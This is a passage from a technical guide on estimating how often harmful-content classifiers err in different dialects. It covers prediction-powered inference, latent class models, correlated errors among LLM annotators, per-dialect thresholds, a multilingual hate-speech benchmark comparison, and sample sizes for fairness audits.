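If the machine labels are too strict, they are too strict in both the audit sample and the larger set, and the error cancels on average. So the estimate is unbiased however bad the machine annotator is, even if it shares errors with the classifier. But PPI assumes that speakers' labels are right and that the audit sample is a random draw from the same texts. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate becomes biased if prevalence differs between the two sets. If speakers label extra high-scoring texts,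 the developer has to reweight them first, as in the previous section.

The false negative rate needs an extra step because it is a ratio:

false negative rate = share of texts that are harmful and unflagged / share of texts that are harmful

The developer can apply PPI to each share and then divide. Suppose an annotator labels 100,000 messages and speakers label a random 600 of them (the counts are invented):

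| | Annotator, all 100,000 | Annotator, audit sample | Speakers, audit sample |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 9,250 | 56 | 30 |
| Harmful and unflagged | 5,410 | 33 | 6 |

1. The share of harmful messages is 9.25% + (30 − 56)/600, or 4.92%.
2. The share that are harmful and unflagged is 5.41% + (6 − 33)/600, or 0.91%.
3. The false negative rate is 0.91/4.92, or about 18.5%.

The annotator's labels alone would give 58%, and the speakers' labels alone 20%. PPI has removed nearly all of the annotator's bias, but the speakers' labels never had that bias, so adding the annotator's labels is worthwhile only if they make the estimate more precise.

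Here it makes the estimate much less precise. The next table shows the standard error of the false negative rate, in percentage points, with 600 speaker labels and the error rates from the first example. It assumes that the set of machine labels is very large and that the annotator and classifier err independently.

| Method | Annotator's specificity 0.95 | Annotator's specificity 0.99 |
| --- | --- | --- |
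| Speakers' labels alone | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| PPI | 13.8 | 6.6 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 6.6 | 5.2 |

With a specificity of 0.95, the annotator labels about 29 harmless texts in the audit sample as harmful, nearly as many as the 30 that are harmful. This number varies from sample to sample, which makes the corrected estimate vary too.

PPI++ reduces this problem by multiplying the machine labels by a weight. A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the machine labels. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that the estimate stays unbiased for any weight fixed in advance. In the first column, the best weight is about 0.2, which is equivalent to having about 740 speaker labels instead of 600. In the second, the best weight is about 0.55, which is equivalent to having 1,200.

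The developer has to estimate the weight from the audit sample, though, which adds some error. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) worked out when this added error outweighs the benefit. If the labels were numbers with a bell-shaped distribution, PPI++ would help only if the correlation between machine and human labels were above 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. That threshold is 0.06 for 300 labels and 0.19 for 30. Harm labels aren't bell-shaped, and in a random sample of 600 with 30 harmful texts, most of the useful information comes from those 30, so 0.19 is probably a better guide to the risk.

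Using the same labels to choose the weight and calculate the result also makes the usual confidence intervals too narrow. In an experiment with protein data and 20 human labels, Mani and colleagues found that the 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Cross-fitting avoids this by choosing the weight on one half of the labels and using it to calculate the result on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the two results.

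A developer can check whether PPI is worth using before asking speakers for more labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating how many human labels a study needs, given how informative the machine labels are. If the machine labels are uninformative, the study needs as many human labels as it would without PPI.

### Latent class models

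Latent class models go further and use no trusted labels at all. They treat the true label as unknown (latent) and estimate it, together with every labeller's error rates, from the pattern of agreement among several imperfect labellers. Dawid and Skene introduced the best-known version in 1979 to estimate how often doctors made mistakes. For harm labels it works roughly as follows:

1. Take the majority vote on each text as a provisional true label.
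2. Estimate each labeller's sensitivity and specificity against the provisional labels.
3. Use those rates to calculate the probability that each text is harmful, given who labelled it "harmful".
4. Repeat the second and third steps with these probabilities until the results stop changing.

Suppose three labellers each have a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and 5% of texts are harmful. If all three label a text "harmful", the model calculates a 99.7% probability that it is. The probability is 64% if only two do, and 1% if only one does. The classifier under test can be one of the three labellers, in which case the model directly estimates the classifier's false negative rate.

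The method works because three labellers provide as many independent numbers as there are unknowns. Their labels can form eight patterns, whose shares add up to 100%, so seven of the shares are independent. The seven unknowns are the prevalence and two error rates for each labeller. This count assumes that the labellers' errors are independent. Allowing each pair of labellers to share errors adds two unknowns per pair, one for harmful texts and one for harmless ones, for a total of 13. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* makes the same count for three medical tests and concludes that the data can't determine all the unknowns.

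In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two labellers can be enough if they both label two groups of texts with different prevalence of harm. Each group provides three independent numbers, making six in total for the six unknowns (two prevalences and four error rates). The method requires the labellers' errors to be independent and their error rates to be the same in both groups. Two Moroccan forums, one more abusive than the other, would be a better choice than a group of standard Arabic texts and a group of Moroccan Arabic texts, provided people express harm in much the same way on both forums. Comparing standard and Moroccan Arabic would assume that the annotators are equally accurate in both.

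Language models violate the assumption of independent errors. Suppose the three labellers are the classifier and two language models that make exactly the same mistakes. The language models always give the same label, so the latent class model estimates an error rate of zero for both. With the numbers from the first example, it would estimate a prevalence of 9.25% and a false negative rate of 59% for the classifier, the same wrong estimates that the raw labels gave.

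Real models' errors overlap a lot, though not completely. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used nine models from seven developers to classify how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority label from 100 human annotators per item. On one of the datasets, the models were right 90.9% of the time when all nine agreed. If their errors had been independent, that figure would have been about 99.99%. The models' majority votes were 8 to 22 percentage points less accurate than they would have been with the same error rates but independent errors. Dawid and Skene's method and weighted voting recovered at most 11% of that gap.

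Newer and more accurate models don't solve the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two answers was better. All three were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. The researchers convert such correlations into an equivalent number of independent judges:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

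For these three models it is 1.4. On pairs of answers from a safety dataset, their accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation rose to 0.60. Adding weaker open models to a larger panel of leading ones raised the effective number on the first dataset from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three leading models alone. Neither study covered dialects. If none of the models has seen a new insult, they will probably all miss it, so the correlation could easily be higher for dialects.

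Asking one model several times is no substitute for several labellers. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that repeated answers about the same text were strongly correlated for every model and prompt tested, which made an ordinary latent class model biased and overconfident. The paper proposes a version that also estimates the correlation, but it can't work if the language model gives the same answer every time. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* examines some models from medical statistics that allow for errors shared between tests. Any such model has extra unknowns and so needs further assumptions, which a developer has little basis for choosing without speakers' labels.

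Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, prove that machine labels alone cannot narrow down the prevalence if their errors may be shared in any way. Every value from 0% to 100% remains possible, because the labels might have no connection with the truth. If speakers' labels show that an annotator's sensitivity is at least a and its specificity at least b, the prevalence must lie between (p + b − 1)/b and p/a, where p is the share of items the annotator labels harmful. In the first example, with a at 0.90 and b at 0.95, the range is 4.5% to 10.3%.

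They applied this to 1,000 texts labelled for toxicity by GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2. Experts considered 65% of the texts toxic. Using each model's own error rates, they estimated that between 50% and 71% were toxic. The range widened to 35% to 73% when they kept only the number of models that had called each text toxic. A developer should save each annotator's label separately, because a vote count doesn't show which label came from the accurate model. These ranges don't understate the uncertainty, but they are wide, and they apply to prevalence, so they don't give the classifier's false negative rate.

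### When to use speakers' labels alone

When the developer has a few hundred labels from speakers and about 5% of messages or fewer are harmful, they should usually estimate error rates from those labels alone. The interval will be wide, but it won't depend on an annotator whose accuracy in the dialect nobody has measured well. The case for this is strongest for the false positive rate, because a random sample contains plenty of harmless messages. With 600 labels and the error rates above, the standard error of the false positive rate is only 0.9 percentage points.

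Machine labels can still help choose which texts the speakers read, by sorting unflagged messages into bands as in the previous section. Poor labels used this way only make the estimate less precise, but in Rogan and Gladen's formula they can produce an estimate that looks precise but is wrong.

PPI++ is worth using when the audit sample shows that the annotator rarely mislabels harmless dialect text, since a specificity of 0.99 halved the variance in the example above. However, Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that, when the annotator is no more capable than the model under test, no correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half. In that case, 300 speaker labels with a correction could at best give an estimate as precise as 600 without one.

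All these methods assume the speakers' labels are correct, and even a few mistakes matter when harm is rare. Suppose speakers recognise 95% of harmful messages and mislabel 1% of harmless ones. At 5% prevalence, a classifier that catches 80% of harmful messages would appear to catch 67%, mainly because one in six "harmful" labels would be wrong. In a random sample of 600, speakers would label only about 34 messages "harmful", so a second speaker can recheck all of them in less than an hour. The second speaker shouldn't see the classifier's decisions, and should recheck the messages it caught as well as those it missed. Otherwise the check would correct labels that wrongly count against the classifier but leave those where the classifier and the first speaker made the same mistake.

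## Comparing error rates between dialects

A classifier clearly serves one dialect worse than another if it flags more of the harmless texts and also misses more of the harmful ones. Often only one of the two rates is higher. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 20% of harmless texts in Moroccan Arabic and 5% in Egyptian Arabic, but misses 10% of harmful texts in Moroccan and 30% in Egyptian. Moroccans have more posts wrongly removed, while Egyptians see more abuse. Which group is worse off depends on how much damage each error does. The reason the rates differ also matters, because the operator may be able to fix a difference like this by changing the threshold for one dialect.

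F1 alone doesn't show whether a classifier's errors are mostly false positives or false negatives. Among models with similar macro F1 on Arabic sexism, Bazaid and Zubiaga found that GPT-5.6 Terra tended to flag too much, while smaller fine-tuned models tended to miss sexism phrased as advice or praise.

### Ranking and threshold placement

A classifier's error rates can differ between dialects because it is worse at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones in one dialect, or because it ranks them equally well in both but gives one dialect higher scores overall. The table shows invented scores for eight texts in each dialect.

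| | Four harmful texts | Four harmless texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard language | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 |
| Dialect A | 0.95, 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 | 0.7, 0.6, 0.55, 0.3 |
| Dialect B | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.7, 0.45, 0.3, 0.1 |

A threshold of 0.5 produces no errors in the standard language but flags three of the four harmless texts in Dialect A. Raising the threshold to 0.75 for that dialect removes all the errors. In Dialect B, no threshold removes all the errors. At 0.5 the classifier flags one harmless text and misses two harmful ones. At 0.15 it catches every harmful text but flags three harmless ones, and at 0.75 it flags no harmless texts but misses three harmful ones.

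The usual measure of ranking is AUC, the chance that a random harmful text outscores a random harmless one (ties count as half). AUC is short for the area under the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve, which plots the share of harmful texts caught against the false positive rate at every threshold. An AUC of 1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. In Dialect B, the four harmful texts outscore four, three, two and one of the four harmless texts, which is 10 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 0.625. The AUC is 1 for both the standard language and Dialect A.

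Moving a threshold doesn't change any scores, so it can't change the AUC. If the AUC is low, the developer needs to improve the model or its input, for example by training on dialect text or restoring the native script. But AUC covers every threshold, including ones that would flag half of all harmless posts, so two dialects with the same AUC can still have different miss rates at a false positive rate of 1%.

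*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) suggests also calculating AUC across groups. Pairing the harmless texts in Dialect A with the harmful texts in the standard language gives an AUC of 0.875, even though the AUC within each variety is 1. The lower figure indicates that a shared threshold will produce false positives in Dialect A.

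A deployed classifier can score the same content differently in different languages. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) compared Perspective API's scores for German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines with its scores for English machine translations of the same tweets. The median score was 0.132 in German and 0.012 in English, and a moderator using the scores would remove about four times as many tweets in German. Translating Italian tweets barely changed their scores, so translation alone probably doesn't explain the difference. The tweets had no toxicity labels, so the experiment can't show whether Perspective also did badly at ranking toxic German tweets above non-toxic ones. Perspective API will remain active only until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

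Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Guard*, report both kinds of measure for prompts in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Microsoft's system ranked Tagalog prompts almost as well as English ones (76.1 against 80.0), but its F1 fell from 57.5 to 26.7 and its false positive rate from 7.2% to 3.2%. It probably scores Tagalog too low, in which case a lower threshold would help. (Their ranking score is the area under a different curve, of precision against the share of harm caught. A random ranking scores about the prevalence on that measure, not 50.)

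A gap that persists at every shared threshold doesn't prove that the ranking is at fault. *How AI Fails* (2025) reports that a toxicity model had a higher false positive rate on African American English than on standard American English whatever threshold the operator chose. But that comparison assumes that both varieties share a threshold. Dialect A's false positive rate is also at least as high as the standard language's at every shared threshold, yet giving Dialect A its own threshold removes every error.

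### Separate thresholds for each dialect

The right confidence threshold can vary a lot between languages. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) describes models that sort requests to a virtual assistant and answer only when their confidence is high enough. Keeping errors among those answers to 5% required a threshold of 0.52 in English and between 0.44 and 0.94 across the languages tested. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of speech systems, says that when programs verify a speaker's identity, unfamiliar accents disrupt where scores fall far more than how they rank. If dialects affect text classifiers similarly, it makes sense to try a new threshold before training a new model.

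*One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (Vangala and Vangala, 2026) tested systems that label a text automatically if their confidence score passes a threshold and send the rest to people. The target was for at most 10% of all texts to get a wrong automatic label. A single threshold for news in 16 African languages met this target on average, but only 79.5% of the automatic labels for Somali articles were correct. A separate Somali threshold raised this to 94.4%, but increased the share of Somali articles sent to people from 9.5% to 43%.

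Separate thresholds helped little where the model couldn't tell the categories apart. Its automatic sentiment labels were right only 34% of the time for tweets in Oromo and 38% for tweets in Tigrinya, about as often as random guesses among three options. Neither language was in its training data. The separate thresholds met the target by sending 97% of Oromo tweets and 95% of Tigrinya tweets to people.

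Vangala and Vangala found that 100 to 200 labels per language were enough to set a threshold. But they were classifying topics and sentiment, and none of their categories was as rare as harm. If 1% of messages are harmful, a random sample of 200 will include about two harmful ones. Using a separate threshold for each dialect also requires a program to identify the dialect of each message, which is difficult for short, mixed or romanised text.

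A developer can equalise false positive rates using only harmless texts, which are easy to find. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a paper on machine translation, describes separate toxicity thresholds for many pairs of languages, each set to flag about 5% of professionally written harmless sentences. The same method would need only a few hundred harmless posts in a dialect. But it wouldn't equalise miss rates. If the threshold were 0.75 for both Dialect A and Dialect B, the classifier would have no false positives in either dialect, but it would miss none of the harm in A and three quarters of it in B.

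### Five systems in eleven languages

In October 2026, Sabadin and colleagues published a comparison that measured ranking and both error rates. They used HateCheck for English and Multilingual HateCheck for ten other languages. The Hindi sentences in Multilingual HateCheck are in Latin letters.

For each language, the test used 138 to 145 hateful sentences and 882 to 973 harmless ones. The hateful sentences express implicit hate, meaning that they demean a group without slurs, swearing or explicit insults. The harmless ones resemble hate on the surface and include counter-speech, harmless swearing and neutral mentions of minorities.

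The five systems were a list of offensive words, an XLM-R toxicity classifier, two sizes of Qwen3Guard and a seven-billion-parameter version of PolyGuard. The guard models judged all the hateful sentences and at least 418 harmless ones per language. The table gives AUC for the four trained systems. The last column gives the balanced accuracy of individual native speakers, which is the average of the share of hateful sentences and the share of harmless sentences they labelled correctly. Balanced accuracy equals AUC when each text gets a single yes-or-no label.

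| Language | Toxicity classifier | Qwen3Guard 0.6B | Qwen3Guard 8B | PolyGuard | Native speakers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Mandarin | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Spanish | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Italian | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Dutch | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| German | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
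| Portuguese | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| French | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Polish | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| Arabic | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Romanised Hindi | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.92 |

The larger guard models did much better than the small one in nine languages, with an average AUC of 0.81 against 0.65. In Arabic and romanised Hindi they stayed near chance, even though PolyGuard's training data included both languages. The larger models' AUC therefore varied more between languages, with a difference between highest and lowest of 0.33 for PolyGuard and 0.29 for the large Qwen3Guard, compared with 0.20 for the small Qwen3Guard.

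Native speakers did reliably better than the system in 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language. The four exceptions were PolyGuard in Dutch and the three guard models in French, where the speakers called 55% of the harmless sentences hateful.

The next table shows the share of harmless sentences flagged, then the share of implicit hate missed, at each system's usual threshold.

| System | English | Arabic | Romanised Hindi |
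| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word list | 52.7% / 60.7% | 4.3% / 100% | 0% / 100% |
| Toxicity classifier | 51.8% / 42.1% | 43.9% / 51.7% | 57.7% / 18.6% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 41.3% / 15.0% | 43.4% / 49.7% | 22.7% / 72.1% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 26.2% / 8.6% | 28.7% / 63.4% | 19.9% / 77.1% |
| PolyGuard | 60.7% / 0.7% | 69.0% / 15.9% | 56.7% / 40.0% |

In romanised Hindi, the larger Qwen3Guard flagged fewer harmless sentences than in any other language, but it also missed 77% of the hate. Its false positive rate alone would suggest that it treats Hindi speakers best. If a system flagged sentences at random, its two error rates would add up to about 100%. For this model they add up to 97% in romanised Hindi and 35% in English. The word list had no false positives in Hindi because its Hindi entries are in Devanagari script and matched nothing.

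Tasawong and colleagues' results show the same pattern. OpenAI's moderation system had a false positive rate of 0% in Burmese, but its F1 was also 0 because it caught no harmful prompts. LionGuard 2, which wasn't built for Burmese, flagged 13.9% of harmless prompts in Burmese and 46.2% in English. Its F1 was 23.9 in Burmese and 81.1 in English.

In Arabic, the larger Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard both had an AUC of 0.59, but Qwen3Guard missed most of the hate, while PolyGuard flagged most of the harmless sentences. Moving either model's threshold would mainly exchange one error for the other. The toxicity classifier shows the same exchange between languages. Its typical score for a harmless sentence was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. So it missed 54% of implicit hate in French but only 25% in Portuguese, where it flagged more harmless sentences.

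These figures come from sentences that people wrote to be difficult, so they aren't error rates for ordinary messages. A model that can't separate implicit hate from counter-speech may still separate threats from small talk. The implicit hate in each language comes from only about 20 templates. The hateful and harmless sentences aren't matched pairs, so differences in subject may affect the ranking. HateCheck has also been public since 2021, so some of the systems may have trained on it, which would inflate their scores.

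The guard models were also doing a task they weren't designed for. *PolyGuard* (2025) presents a tool for moderating requests to language models and the models' answers. Sabadin and colleagues gave it each sentence as a request with an empty answer. This could explain some of its high false positive rate, but it doesn't easily explain why the ranking was so much worse in Arabic and Hindi than in other languages.

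The researchers also have a commercial interest. Sabadin founded and runs Tuteliq, which develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour online, and the other two hold positions there. The paper argues that existing systems rely too much on wording, a view that favours the company's approach. The researchers disclosed this interest, tested none of their own products, and released their code and each system's output, so others can check the numbers.

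Other research partly supports the findings. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services, which missed implicit hate and over-flagged counter-speech and reclaimed slurs. *Unseen Harm* (Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift, 2026) tested five language models on Urdu written in its own script, in Latin letters and mixed with English. Protection was uneven across scripts, but leading closed models missed much less harm than smaller open ones. Spoken Urdu is close to Hindi, so the near-chance results for romanised Hindi may not apply to the strongest current models.

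### The gap between the best and worst dialects

A study of many dialects will often report the difference between the highest and lowest error rates. This gap is larger than zero even when the classifier treats every dialect alike. Suppose the true error rate is exactly 10% in each of ten dialects, and speakers label 100 texts in each. The measured rates will vary by chance with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. The highest and lowest of ten such values are on average about 3.08 standard deviations apart, so the expected gap is 9.2 points. Sabadin and colleagues got the same figure by simulation, along with the others in this table:

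| Dialects compared | 100 texts each | 200 texts each | 400 texts each | 800 texts each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 6.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.5 | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 11.1 | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.0 |

Halving the gap in error rates expected by chance takes four times as many texts. Adding dialects widens this gap, so a study of 20 dialects will tend to report more inequality than a study of five, even if the true error rate is the same for every dialect.

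A permutation test shows whether a measured gap is larger than chance would produce:

1. For every text, record whether the classifier got it wrong, and pool the records from all the dialects.
2. Shuffle the records and deal them out again, giving each dialect as many as it had before.
3. Calculate the gap between the highest and lowest error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps several thousand times.

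The average gap across the shuffles is the gap to expect if dialect makes no difference. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the measured gap. In the example with ten dialects and 100 texts each, about one shuffle in 20 would give a gap above 13 points, so a measured gap of 12 points would be weak evidence of unequal treatment.

If texts come in groups, such as sentences from one template or posts by one author, the developer has to shuffle whole groups. In the eleven-language study, grouping made the expected gap for implicit hate about 1.7 times as large as for independent sentences, so about 140 sentences per language gave roughly as much information as 50 independent ones.

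The gap in missed hate was still far larger than expected by chance. For the larger Qwen3Guard it was 68.6 points, with 23.5 expected, and it remained well above chance without Hindi. PolyGuard's gap in false positives, however, was 12.3 points, with 12.6 expected by chance. The evidence that PolyGuard flags Arabic speakers more is therefore weak, though there is good evidence that it protects them less. Sabadin and colleagues nevertheless present Arabic as affected by both errors, emphasising that PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language.

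An ordinary bootstrap interval around the gap between the highest and lowest error rates is unreliable. The measured gap already includes chance variation, and each resample adds more, which pushes the interval upwards. Because the gap is never negative, the interval also can't include zero unless some resamples give every dialect exactly the same rate. In Sabadin and colleagues' simulations, 95% intervals never contained a true gap of zero, and contained a true gap of 10 points only 64% to 76% of the time.

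Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, recommend reporting the variance of the error rates across groups instead, after subtracting the part due to sampling:

corrected variance = variance of the measured rates − average sampling variance

In the ten-dialect example, each rate has a sampling variance of 3², or 9, and the measured rates will also have a variance of about 9, so subtracting the sampling variance leaves about zero. For bootstrap intervals, the researchers subtract roughly twice as much, because resampling adds the sampling error a second time. In their simulations with no true differences, these intervals contained the true value more than 99% of the time, while uncorrected ones never did. A variance doesn't identify the worst-served dialect, so a developer still needs to report each dialect's error rates with Wilson intervals.

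### How many labels a comparison needs

Sabadin and colleagues calculate that about 200 texts per dialect give an 80% chance of detecting one dialect with an error rate of 20% when the others are at 10%. Detecting a rate of 15% takes about 800 texts per dialect. These numbers are roughly the same whether the study covers 5, 10 or 20 dialects.

The counts apply separately to harmless and harmful texts. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for comparing two groups. With equal numbers in each, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, it becomes

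texts per dialect = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. For rates of 10% and 20%, the answer is 196. If 5% of messages are harmful, speakers would have to label about 206 random messages in each dialect to compare false positive rates, but about 3,900 to compare miss rates.

With 300 randomly sampled texts labelled in each of two dialects, a developer would have about 285 harmless texts and 15 harmful ones per dialect. That is enough to detect the difference between a false positive rate of 5% in one dialect and 12% in the other. But if the classifier missed 20% of the harmful texts in one dialect, it would have to miss roughly 65% in the other for the developer to reliably detect a difference.

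The same problem can affect false positive rates when a test set contains few harmless texts. Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, compared error rates by language for a classifier of TikTok videos. The classifier wrongly flagged 2 of 12 harmless videos whose language a program couldn't identify and 4 of 46 harmless English videos, so the false positive rate was 8 percentage points higher for the first group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the Wilson interval for 2 in 12 runs from 5% to 45%.

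They did find a clear difference in how much text reaches the classifier. The system reads only the first 64 subwords of the text from each video, and its tokeniser splits Vietnamese more finely than English, so the classifier receives a smaller share of the Vietnamese text. This check needed no harm labels, so they could use all 790 videos. A developer with very few native-speaker labels can run the same check on a dialect by comparing how much of each message reaches the classifier.
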